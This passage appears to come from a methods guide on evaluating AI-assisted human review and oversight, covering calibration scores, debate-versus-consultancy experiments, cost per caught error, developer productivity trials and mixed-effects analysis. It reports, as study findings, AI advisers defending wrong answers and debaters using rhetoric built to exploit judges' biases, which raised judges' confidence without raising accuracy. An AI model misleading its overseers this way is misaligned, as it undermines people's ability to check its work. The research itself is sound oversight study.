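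| 75% | 40 (10) | 20 (6) |
| 90% | 20 (2) | 90 (20) |
| All | 120 (36) | 120 (30) |
| **Score** | | |
| Calibration term | 0.0000 | 0.0116 |
| Resolution term | 0.0125 | 0.0029 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.2100 | 0.1875 |
| Brier score | 0.1975 | 0.1962 |
| Log score | −0.83 | −0.87 |

Assistance reduces the total number of errors by six, but the number of wrong verdicts given with 90% confidence rises from 2 to 20. If a second reviewer rechecks only the less confident verdicts and corrects half the errors among them, 19 errors remain without assistance and 25 with it. But the unassisted team has to recheck 100 changes, compared with 30 for the assisted team.

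The Brier score hardly reflects the problem, because the gain in accuracy offsets the loss in calibration and resolution, but the log score gets worse. When two proper scores give different results like this, the choice between them depends on how harmful a confident error is, so researchers should also report the number of errors made above the confidence level the team would use as a cut-off.

In this table the event is "the verdict is right", so the uncertainty term depends on the reviewers' accuracy and differs between arms. Researchers can instead ask reviewers for the probability that a change contains a bug. The Brier score is the same, but the uncertainty term is then 0.25 in both arms. Any gain in accuracy appears in the other two terms, which makes the arms easier to compare.

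### Why calibration error looks too high in small samples

The most common summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, researchers sort judgments into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of judgments in its bin.

Chance makes this figure too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated reviewer makes 100 judgments, with 20 in each of five bins between 50% and 100%. The share of correct verdicts in a bin will seldom match the stated confidence exactly, and these gaps don't cancel out because the measure ignores their direction. The expected result is about 0.07, although the true error is zero. It would be about 0.016 with 2,000 judgments in the same five bins, and about 0.10 with 100 judgments in ten bins. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*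 (2019) points out that the size of this bias can differ between the models under comparison. It can also differ between study arms, so an arm can look worse calibrated only because it has fewer judgments.

Using fewer bins reduces the bias but can hide real errors, since overconfidence and underconfidence within one bin cancel out. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins depends on the sample size, and that bins with equal numbers of judgments work better than bins of equal width.

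A *debiased* estimate subtracts the error that chance would produce. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) shows that the calibration term of the Brier score has the same problem. To correct it, researchers subtract *o*(1 − *o*)/(*n* − 1) from the squared gap in each group of *n* judgments. In the example above, the terms become about −0.004 without assistance and 0.006 with it. A negative value means only that the gaps were smaller than chance would usually make them.

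For a comparison of two arms, the Brier or log score is a better main result than calibration error because neither score requires bins. Average confidence minus accuracy also requires no bins, and it shows whether people are overconfident overall. If researchers also report calibration error, they should debias it and give a confidence interval, for which *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides a method.

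### Human judges of debates and single advisers

The best evidence on confidence in AI oversight comes from experiments that compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser is right only half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered two-option questions about stories they could not read. The advisers had the story and could quote short passages from it. When the advisers were people, most of them from a university debating team, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When the adviser was GPT-4, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The researchers began the consultancies months after the debates, with a somewhat different group of participants, so the ten-point gap with human advisers may not be due to debate alone.

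Calibration error was 0.11 in the human debates and 0.17 in the human consultancies. The smaller number of consultancies (96, compared with 154 debates) would explain only about 0.015 of this difference if judgments were spread evenly over five bins. Judges were overconfident at the top of the scale in every arm. Even in human debates, they were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

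The log scores are less encouraging than the accuracy figures. Judges in human consultancies picked the right answer in three cases out of four, but their log scores averaged −1.24, including a small penalty for each extra round. Without that penalty they would have scored roughly −1, no better than someone who said "50%" every time, because their confident errors cancelled out the benefit of their correct answers.

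In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions, and all the advisers were AIs. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, and their Brier scores were also better with debate. When the researchers discarded debate judgments below 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. Judges were underconfident in debates, but the confidence scale ran only from 5% to 95%, so they could not report certainty. The researchers selected 21 of 30 judges for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, and less careful judges might be less well calibrated.

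Those judges had little prior opinion about the stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it with help from GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and fell from 61% to 60% with a single adviser. Debate's advantage was 15 points among people with mainstream views and a statistically insignificant 5 points among sceptics.

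The Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with a single adviser. Saying "50%" about every claim would almost certainly have scored 0.25, so people with a single adviser did worse than that. Another version of the Brier score doubles every value, but overconfident people who were wrong 30% of the time could hardly have scored 0.231 on it.

Most of the damage came from wrong advice. According to the published counts, judges ended up right in 84% of the sessions in which the adviser was right and 37% of those in which it was wrong, down from 61% before they heard the wrong advice. Judges' confidence did not reveal the problem. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20 points with a single adviser and 10 points with debate.

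*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known facts about science and technology. Each participant judged one question.

| Carro and colleagues | Accuracy before → after | Average confidence (0–100) before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser (80 people) | 51% → 49% | 57 → 73 |
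| Debate (92 people) | 41% → 58% | 58 → 68 |

Single advisers made people much more confident without making them more accurate. The evidence that debate improved accuracy is weaker than it looks, because the debate group happened to start below 50% accuracy, so people who abandoned their first answers and guessed would also have improved. The groups' final accuracies differ by 9 points, with an approximate 95% interval from −6 to 24.

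Confidence was still somewhat useful for ranking judgments. Among people who judged a question after reading a debate about it, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% for those whose confidence was at least 85. A team could use such ratings to decide which judgments to recheck, but a rating of 85 does not mean an 85% chance of being right.

Confidence can also be unrelated to accuracy. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates about detective stories. Most of the debates contained rhetoric designed to exploit cognitive biases. The most confident judges were right less than half the time.

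### How researchers ask for confidence

The confidence scale determines what researchers can calculate. Carro and colleagues labelled theirs from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident". Someone guessing between two answers might reasonably choose 10 on that scale, but has a 50% chance of being right. The rise in confidence from 57 to 73 is therefore better evidence than the gap between 73 and the accuracy of 49%. Liu and colleagues' seven-point scale can show whether more confident people are right more often, but not whether they are calibrated. Asking participants for the probability that each answer is correct avoids both problems.

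Incentives can make people take the question seriously. Michael and colleagues showed judges the score they would get if each answer were right, and ranked them on a leaderboard by average log score. A ranking can undermine a proper scoring rule, though, because someone who only wants to finish first may gamble on extreme probabilities. In the blood-cell experiment, each person's Brier score instead set their chance of winning a $4 bonus.

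Proper scoring rules remove the reason to misreport confidence, but this does not teach people how much they know. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites earlier research in which neither these rules nor telling people the right answers improved their calibration.

Asking people for their confidence both before and after advice shows how much the advice changed each person's confidence. But the first question may change how people use the advice, and first answers can be a poor baseline, as they were in the trial with kidney specialists. Studies therefore still need a separate unassisted arm.

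### Averages that hide individual reviewers

A group of reviewers can look calibrated even when none of its members are. Suppose two reviewers judge the same number of cases and always report 80% confidence, but one is right 95% of the time and the other 65%. Their pooled verdicts are right 80% of the time, so the pooled calibration error is zero. Yet a team that trusted both equally would recheck too much of the first reviewer's work and too little of the second's.

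Real reviewers differ this much. In the study by Michael and colleagues, two judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, while average accuracy was 84%. In the blood-cell experiment, some people spread their answers over the whole scale and others used only a few near-certain values.

Measuring one person's calibration often takes 100 judgments or more, according to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study judged an average of about nine debates and seven consultancies each, and those in the two 2026 debate experiments judged one debate or consultancy each. With so few judgments per person, these studies can show how a protocol affects a group's confidence, but not which reviewers a team should trust.

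### Calibration at a different error rate

Reviewers who are calibrated in a study may not be calibrated at work if errors are rarer there. Suppose that half the changes in a study have bugs, and that of the changes reviewers rate as 80% likely to have a bug, 80% do. That rating is then four times as common among buggy changes as among sound ones. If only 5% of changes at work have bugs and reviewers rate them in the same way, the odds of a bug after an 80% rating are 4 × 5/95, or about 0.21, so only about 17% of changes with that rating would have a bug.

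Judges can also be underconfident. Suppose they are calibrated with an adviser that is right half the time, and they give an answer it defends a 70% chance of being correct. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, the same rating should correspond to odds of 9 × 7/3, or a probability of about 95%, so judges who still said 70% would be far too cautious. Michael and colleagues note that a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time, unlike their consultants.

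People may adjust their confidence ratings if they know or notice how common errors are, but not necessarily by the right amount. Researchers can test calibration at the error rate they expect in use, or report Brier scores separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong, so that others can reweight the scores for a different error rate, as they would accuracy.

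## Cost-adjusted measures

The measures so far leave out the burden a protocol imposes. Whether the AI critique in the constructed example is worth its extra time and false alarms depends on how much those matter, and on what a team could achieve by using the same resources for something else, such as a second reviewer.

### What checking costs

A full comparison counts four costs:

- the reviewers' time
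- the use of AI models
- the work of following up false alarms
- the harm from errors that escape

An hour of review can be worth more than the reviewer's wage when reviewers are scarce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose developers proposed 3.1 times as many code changes in April 2026 as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. In such a team, spending two extra minutes on one change may leave another unreviewed.

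Model use is often cheap by comparison. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a cost of $0.34 to $2.41 per scientific paper for AI reviewers billed by use. But giving one AI reviewer structured instructions instead of a bare prompt raised its cost about fivefold and its running time about sixfold. These figures exclude the work of judging whether the AI's comments were right.

That work can decide how much a team saves. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on US food-assistance payments. Ordinary review alone cost 8.0 times as much as ordinary review combined with AI flags when a flag took 2.5 minutes to check, but only 4.2 times as much when it took 10 minutes. (These are medians for the jurisdictions where both methods met the target.)

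The cost of escaped errors is usually the hardest to estimate, because the harm comes later and often falls on someone else. Researchers can leave this cost unspecified and report how high it would have to be for assistance to be worth using.

### Cost per caught error

Suppose the reviewers in the constructed example face 1,000 changes, of which 5% have bugs. Each false alarm takes a programmer half an hour to resolve, and the critic costs almost nothing to run. In a third arm, two unassisted reviewers judge every change separately, and a change is flagged if either reviewer flags it. If their errors are independent, both miss a bug 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both pass a sound change 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

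| Per 1,000 changes (rounded) | One unassisted reviewer | One assisted reviewer | Two unassisted reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs caught, out of 50 | 25 | 32.5 | 37.5 |
| False alarms | 95 | 190 | 180 |
| Hours of reviewing | 167 | 200 | 333 |
| Hours spent on false alarms | 47.5 | 95 | 90 |
| Total hours | 214 | 295 | 424 |
| Average hours per caught bug | 8.6 | 9.1 | 11.3 |
| Hours per additional caught bug | – | 10.8 | 25.7 |

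The *cost per caught error* is an arm's total cost divided by the number of errors it catches. The *incremental cost per additional caught error* is the difference in cost between two arms divided by the difference in errors caught. An assisted reviewer takes 81 more hours than an unassisted one and catches 7.5 more bugs, or about 11 hours per extra bug. The pair takes about 26 more hours than the assisted reviewer for each extra bug it catches.

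Average hours per bug can mislead because they spread the time spent finding the last few bugs over all the others. Suppose each missed bug loses a team 20 hours. The pair's average of 11.3 hours per bug makes it look worthwhile, but a team that already had an assisted reviewer would spend 129 more hours to catch five more bugs, which would save it only 100 hours.

Averages also favour systems that do little at very low cost. In Litvak's benchmark of AI peer reviewers, the cheapest system caught 36 of the 100 planted errors at a tenth of a cent per caught error. The system that caught the most found 71, at about 4 cents each. Its 35 additional errors cost about 8 cents each, which is trivial if the errors matter at all. But it also made 312 more comments. If a person spent five minutes checking each one, that would add about 45 minutes of work per additional error.

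The incremental cost also depends on what a team already uses. Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing tool in the same benchmark, cost about $50 a paper and caught 57 errors, or $8.77 per error. The general-purpose AI models together caught 91 errors, and adding both commercial tools in the test raised this to 93. Even if Refine.ink found both extra errors, a team already using all those models would pay about $250 for each.

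### Net benefit

*Net benefit* puts every result on one scale by giving each kind of mistake an explicit price. In hours, it is

net benefit = *v* × errors caught − *f* × false alarms − reviewing time − model cost

Here *v* is the harm avoided by catching an error, less the cost of fixing it during review, and *f* is the cost of a false alarm. The best arm is the one with the highest net benefit, and it changes with the prices:

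| Value of catching a bug | Cost of a false alarm | One unassisted reviewer | One assisted reviewer | Two unassisted reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.5 hours | **36** | 30 | −49 |
| 20 hours | 0.5 hours | 286 | **355** | 326 |
| 40 hours | 0.5 hours | 786 | 1,005 | **1,076** |
| 20 hours | 2 hours | **143** | 70 | 56 |
| 40 hours | 2 hours | 643 | 720 | **806** |

If each false alarm takes half an hour, the assisted reviewer is the best choice when catching a bug is worth between about 11 and 26 hours. This range narrows as false alarms take longer. If they take more than about an hour and a half each, either one unassisted reviewer or two will have a higher net benefit than the assisted reviewer, whatever a bug is worth.

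Assigning the same value to every bug can make assistance look worthwhile when it is not. Suppose a fifth of the bugs are serious and worth 80 hours each, and the rest are worth 5 hours, for an average of 20. If both arms catch the same serious bugs, as in the earlier example of weighted recall, the additional bugs that assisted reviewers catch are all minor. Each is worth 5 hours but takes 11 to catch, so the assistance is not worthwhile, even though the average bug is worth 20 hours.

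Medical researchers often express net benefit in *true positives*, which are correctly detected cases, and derive the relative weights of errors from a *threshold probability*. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* compares net benefit to profit, with true positives as income, false positives as spending and an exchange rate between the two. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that someone who would treat a patient at a 5% risk of disease, but not below it, implicitly considers a missed disease 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment (95%/5%). In the constructed example, this exchange rate gives a net benefit of 25 − 95/19 = 20 for one unassisted reviewer, 22.5 for the assisted reviewer and 28 for the pair.

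This version leaves out reviewing time, and including it can reverse the order. If each false alarm takes half an hour, a ratio of 19 makes each caught bug worth 9.5 hours. After subtracting reviewing time at that rate, the single unassisted reviewer ranks first with 2.5, followed by the assisted reviewer with 1.4 and the pair with −7.

### Comparing arms at equal cost

Assisted review takes 81 hours more than unassisted review, so a fairer comparison gives the unassisted arm those extra hours too. At half an hour per false alarm, 81 hours is enough for a second unassisted reviewer to check 386 of the 1,000 changes, including the follow-up of that reviewer's false alarms. The unassisted arm would then catch 29.8 bugs, compared with 32.5 for the assisted arm, which reduces the advantage of assistance from 7.5 bugs to 2.7. If each false alarm took two hours, the same calculation would give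 the unassisted arm 33.3 bugs, slightly more than the assisted arm.

The rule for combining verdicts also matters. With a majority vote, three unassisted reviewers catch any given bug 50% of the time, the same as one reviewer alone. The vote reduces false alarms from 95 to 27 but adds 333 hours of reviewing, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding a false alarm is worth at least about five hours of reviewing.

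These calculations assume that reviewers make independent errors, but real reviewers tend to miss the same things. Suppose half of the 50 bugs are obvious and half are subtle, and each reviewer catches 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. One reviewer still catches 25 bugs, but the pair catches 33 instead of 37.5, which is only half a bug more than the assisted reviewer catches. If the false alarms stay the same, moving from the assisted reviewer to the pair takes about 257 additional hours per extra bug, up from 26.

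Extra AI reviews can also be redundant. When Litvak ran each general-purpose model on the papers three more times, the repeated runs found no additional errors, so paying for them was a waste in that test. Combining different models found many additional errors. Researchers should measure how well pairs of reviewers perform instead of calculating it from individual results. If several people have judged each case separately, researchers can pair up their existing verdicts at no extra cost.

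Studies can also fix the budget in advance. *PairAudit* (2026) tests ways of choosing which network-security cases people should review. It gives each method the same review budget and counts the reviews used to decide whether to switch methods toward that budget. On one dataset, the new method led to 328 corrections and the old one to 225.

### Saving time by checking less

Assistance can also make work faster but less accurate. For such cases, Lijo (2026) proposes a *break-even defect cost* in *Counting the Bandages*. It is the time saved per task divided by the increase in the share of results that contain an error. If an escaped error takes longer than this to fix, the faster method is not worth using.

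Lijo applies the measure to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. The break-even cost is 11.5/0.245, or about 47 minutes, so using GPT-4 saved time overall only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less time than that. By contrast, the physicians who used GPT-4 to decide how to manage patients took two minutes longer per case and scored higher.

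Lijo also offers a model of how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a share *q* of an AI's drafts contain an error, and the time needed to find one follows an exponential distribution with a mean of κ minutes. After *V* minutes of checking, the chance that a draft still has an undetected error is *q*e^(−*V*/κ). Another minute finds such an error with a probability of about that chance divided by κ, and saves *c* − *R* minutes, where *c* is the cost of an escaped error and *R* the cost of repairing one in time. Checking is therefore worthwhile until the chance of an undetected error falls to

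κ/(*c* − *R*)

With κ = 5, *c* = 600 and *R* = 10, this is about 0.85%. The result does not depend on *q*, so until the AI's own error rate drops below 0.85%, a better AI reduces checking time but not the number of errors that escape. The model assumes that reviewers know the AI's error rate and raise no false alarms. Lijo found that the exact result does not hold under other assumptions about how people search.

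Lijo tested some of these ideas on AI reviewers only, so the results may not hold for people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. Each lookup showed one line of a company's accounts. Under the model's instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, which equals the expected time lost by not checking when 4.5% of briefs (27/600) contain an error.

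| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The 4.5% break-even rate applies to a choice between checking everything and checking nothing. At the catch rates in the table, a single lookup would be worthwhile if more than about 1.6% of briefs had errors, and would be better than a full check until the error rate reached about 6%. These thresholds are rough because each catch rate comes from only 25 briefs. When the model was given the true error rate and could choose how much to check, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews.

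When 30% of briefs had errors but the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the model made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it had the correct rate, and it let an error through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Using the stated time values, the fewer lookups saved about 21 minutes per brief, while the missed errors caused 135 minutes of harm.

Checking can also add cost without reducing errors. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Having Haiku write the briefs and Sonnet check them cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet alone write them, and the final briefs contained no errors either way.

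### Measured time and felt time

Researchers need to measure time, because people's impressions of it can be badly wrong. The clearest evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, though it concerns writing code with AI rather than reviewing code. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The developers described each task and forecast how long it would take before the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

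The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Their logged task times were actually 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). On the tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the recordings and 24% by the logs. Developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output, so checking explains only part of the slowdown.

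The size of the slowdown depends on how researchers average it. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that AI increased time by 19% on a typical task but by 24% in total hours, which is the more useful figure for a budget. With a method better suited to so few developers, the interval for the 19% figure just included zero. The data are also consistent with AI having helped on between 3% and 82% of tasks. This range is wide because no developer did the same task with and without AI.

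The tools in that trial are now old. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among ten developers from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The study therefore probably missed the people and tasks for which AI saved the most time. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have made this worse. Some participants were also less likely to finish tasks when AI was forbidden. Those who ran several AI agents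 at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates that AI could have saved 20% after adjusting for these selection effects, compared with about 6% in the raw data. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large effect. Studies of oversight could have the same selection problem if reviewers come to depend on AI and avoid the unassisted arm.

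One way around the problem is to give every participant AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all worked on the same programming task and were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight. This design measures the benefit of a better assistant, but not the benefit of having an assistant at all.

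Cheaper methods, such as surveys and AI-generated estimates, give weaker evidence. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. The gap may arise because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. Likewise, a reviewer who writes more comments per hour is not necessarily doing more useful work. METR (2026) also used an AI model to estimate time savings from records of its own staff's work with a coding agent. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, and METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

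### Time limits and unfinished reviews

A time limit can hide a difference in speed. Suppose half the changes in the constructed example take an unassisted reviewer 5 minutes and half take 15, while an assisted reviewer needs 6 and 18. Without a limit, the averages are 10 and 12 minutes. If the organisers stop every review at 10 minutes, the recorded averages are 7.5 and 8, and the difference shrinks from 2 minutes to 0.5. The limit may also lower recall more in the slower arm, which makes slower reviewing look less accurate.

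Researchers should report how many reviews in each arm reached the time limit. They can also record when each reviewer found each error, and compare how many errors the two arms had caught after 5 minutes, 10 minutes and so on. Leaving out unfinished reviews is risky because they tend to be the hardest.

The first METR trial had no time limit of this kind, but Becker and colleagues asked developers to split up tasks that would take more than two hours, so the results may not apply to larger tasks. About 12% of tasks had not been through code review when the study ended. For these, the researchers filled in the average time that developers spent on corrections after review. They also tried extreme values, adding an hour to the unreviewed tasks in one arm and nothing in the other. The slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%, which suggests that the missing data did not cause it.

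### Confidence intervals for cost ratios

An incremental cost ratio is unstable when the difference in errors caught could be close to zero. In the smallest version of the constructed example, with one reviewer in each arm and different changes for each, the gain in recall was 15 points, with an interval from −2.5 to 32.5. For 1,000 changes with 50 bugs, that ranges from 1.25 fewer bugs caught to 16.25 more. If we treat the extra time as exactly 81 hours, the ratio could be about 5 hours per extra bug or any higher number. It could also be about −65 hours or lower, because the gain could be negative.

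This happens with real data too. In *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events*, one interval for the cost-effectiveness of a heart device included all values below −$692 and above $34,706, but none in between. A negative ratio is also ambiguous, because it can mean that a treatment costs less and works better or costs more and works worse.

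Net benefit avoids these problems because it involves no division. *Cost-Effectiveness of a Home Based Intervention for Secondary Prevention of Readmission* recommends it when the ratio is negative or when the interval for either the cost or the effect includes zero. If catching a bug is worth 20 hours, the assisted arm's net benefit in the example is 69 hours higher than the unassisted arm's, with an interval from −106 to 244. This interval is a single range that includes zero, so the study is too small to settle which arm has the higher net benefit.

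*Extensions to decision curve analysis* suggests calculating such an interval from real data by choosing a few prices in advance and bootstrapping the difference in net benefit at each one, with at least 1,000 samples. *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* describes the *cost-effectiveness acceptability curve*, which shows the results for many prices at once. It plots the probability that the new option is worth its cost against the value placed on each unit of benefit.

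As with win rates, the interval will usually be too narrow if the analysis ignores which verdicts came from the same reviewer. *Methods for analyzing cost effectiveness data from cluster randomized trials* gives an example in which the interval for a cost ratio ran from −162 to 481 when the analysis ignored the grouping of patients, and from −257 to 575 when the analysis included it.

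## Differences among reviewers and cases

If all ten reviewers in the constructed example judge all 120 changes, each arm produces 1,200 verdicts. These carry far less information than 1,200 independent verdicts would, because a reviewer who knows little about security will miss many security bugs, and nearly every reviewer will miss a well-hidden bug. Having the same reviewers judge more changes would add verdicts, but the study would still have sampled only ten people.

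### Clustering and the design effect

Verdicts that share a reviewer or a case tend to be alike, which statisticians call *clustering*. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between clusters. If all reviewers were equally accurate, ρ for reviewers would be zero. When each cluster contributes *m* observations, clustering multiplies the variance of the overall average by the *design effect*:

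design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 120 verdicts per reviewer and a ρ of only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 119 × 0.05, or 6.95, so the 1,200 verdicts estimate average accuracy about as precisely as 173 independent ones would. Verdicts also cluster by case, because some changes are harder to judge than others. If these differences in difficulty account for another 20% of the variation, the equivalent number of independent verdicts falls to about 137.

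In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) lists *pseudoreplication* (treating dependent observations as independent) as a common failure. Lin recommends reporting the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation, which let readers do this calculation themselves.

### Differences in skill and differences in benefit

The design effect applies to the average in one arm. In a comparison of two arms, some of the differences between reviewers cancel out.

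| Invented reviewers | Unassisted recall | Assisted recall | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| B | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| D | 50% | 80% | 30 points |

In a paired design, where every reviewer works both with and without assistance, only differences in how much assistance helps reviewers add to the error of the comparison. A and B differ in skill, but assistance helps them equally, so the estimated gain is 15 points whichever of them takes part. C and D are equally skilled, but the estimated gain would be zero with reviewers like C and 30 points with reviewers like D.

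The same is true of cases. Pairing removes most of the effect of some bugs being harder for everyone, but not the effect of the critic always pointing out some bugs and never pointing out others.

Reviewers' skill matters if each reviewer works in only one arm, because one arm may get the better reviewers. *Cost-efficient designs for three-arm trials with treatment delivered by health professionals* discusses a similar problem with psychiatrists who give patients either medication or a placebo. If every psychiatrist gives both, general differences between psychiatrists don't affect the comparison, so it is more precise than comparing separate groups of psychiatrists.

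### The standard error of the gain

In a fully *crossed design*, every reviewer judges every case, here in both arms. With *R* reviewers and *C* cases, the variance of the assisted-minus-unassisted difference is

2[σ²(reviewer by arm)/*R* + σ²(case by arm)/*C* + σ²(residual)/(*RC*)]

- The *reviewer-by-arm* variance reflects how much reviewers differ in benefit.
- The *case-by-arm* variance reflects how much more assistance helps on some cases than on others.
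- The *residual* variance covers everything else about a single verdict, such as a lapse of attention.

Suppose the three standard deviations are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.45, and ten reviewers judge the 60 buggy changes. The variance is 2[0.0025/10 + 0.01/60 + 0.2025/600], or 0.0015, so the standard error is 0.039. The 15-point gain in recall has a 95% interval from about 7 to 23 points. Treating the 600 verdicts in each arm as independent would give a standard error of 0.028 and a misleadingly narrow interval.

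| Reviewers | Buggy changes | Verdicts in both arms | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 1,200 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 120 | 2,400 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 60 | 2,400 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 120 | 4,800 | 0.024 |
| 10 | no limit | no limit | 0.022 |

Doubling the reviewers reduces the standard error slightly more than doubling the cases, though both give the same number of verdicts. With ten reviewers, the standard error cannot fall below 0.022, because adding cases does not reduce the uncertainty about whether those ten people are typical. If the critic were excellent on some bugs and useless on others, the case-by-arm variance would be larger, and adding cases would help more than adding reviewers.

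Separate groups of reviewers would be much less efficient. If reviewers' skill also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error with ten reviewers in each arm would be 0.059. Reducing it to 0.039 would take about 27 reviewers in each arm, or 54 people instead of ten.

Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, interpret the reviewer-by-arm variance as half the variance of reviewers' true gains. The reviewer-by-arm standard deviation of 0.05 in the example therefore means that gains have a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 7 points. With an average gain of 15 points, 95% of reviewers would gain between about 1 and 29 points. Researchers with no earlier data can guess the range of gains and calculate the variance from it.

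### Mixed-effects models

The formula assumes that no verdicts are missing. It also treats gains in percentage points as comparable across reviewers, although someone who already catches 95% of bugs can gain at most 5 points. A *mixed-effects logistic model* avoids both assumptions. If *p* is the probability that reviewer *r* catches bug *c*, and *A* is 1 with assistance and 0 without, the model is

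log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = β₀ + β₁*A* + *u*₀(*r*) + *u*₁(*r*)*A* + *w*₀(*c*) + *w*₁(*c*)*A*

- β₀ is the log-odds that a typical reviewer catches a typical bug without assistance.
- β₁ is the change in those log-odds with assistance.
- *u*₀(*r*) is how much more skilled than typical reviewer *r* is.
- *u*₁(*r*) is how much more than typical assistance helps that reviewer.
- *w*₀(*c*) is how much easier than typical bug *c* is to catch.
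- *w*₁(*c*) is how much more than typical assistance helps with that bug.

The *u* and *w* terms are *random effects*. The model treats each as a draw from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimates its spread. The terms *u*₀ and *w*₀ are random intercepts, and *u*₁ and *w*₁ are random slopes. The effects are *crossed* because every reviewer sees the same bugs. The model has no separate residual term because *p* already determines the random variation in a yes-or-no outcome. Researchers can fit the same kind of model to the sound changes to study false alarms.

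Leaving out the random slopes is a serious mistake. The model would then allow for differences in skill and difficulty but assume that assistance helps everyone equally on every bug, so its interval for β₁ would usually be too narrow. (With few reviewers, however, software often fails to fit all the slopes.)

Another mistake is to treat the reviewers as a sample but the cases as if they were the only ones that mattered. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* discusses this problem in brain imaging. A common remedy is to run two analyses, one averaging over cases and the other over reviewers, but this still produces too many false positives. A single model with random effects for both reviewers and cases is more reliable.

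Which reviewers benefit most can depend on whether the effect is measured in log-odds or percentage points. A rise from 50% to 65% is an increase of 0.62 in log-odds. The same increase takes a stronger reviewer from 88% to 93%, so β₁ is identical for both even though the weaker reviewer gains 15 percentage points and the stronger one gains 5. Researchers who report that weaker reviewers benefit more should say which scale they used. To report the effect in percentage points, they can average the model's predicted probabilities over reviewers and cases.

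### Multi-reader multi-case methods

Radiologists have long conducted studies of this kind, which they call *multi-reader multi-case* studies. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical study has 4 to 10 readers, with 25 to 100 diseased cases and as many healthy ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve. This area can't be calculated from a single verdict, so researchers calculate one area for each reader in each arm. A model of individual verdicts therefore does not apply directly.

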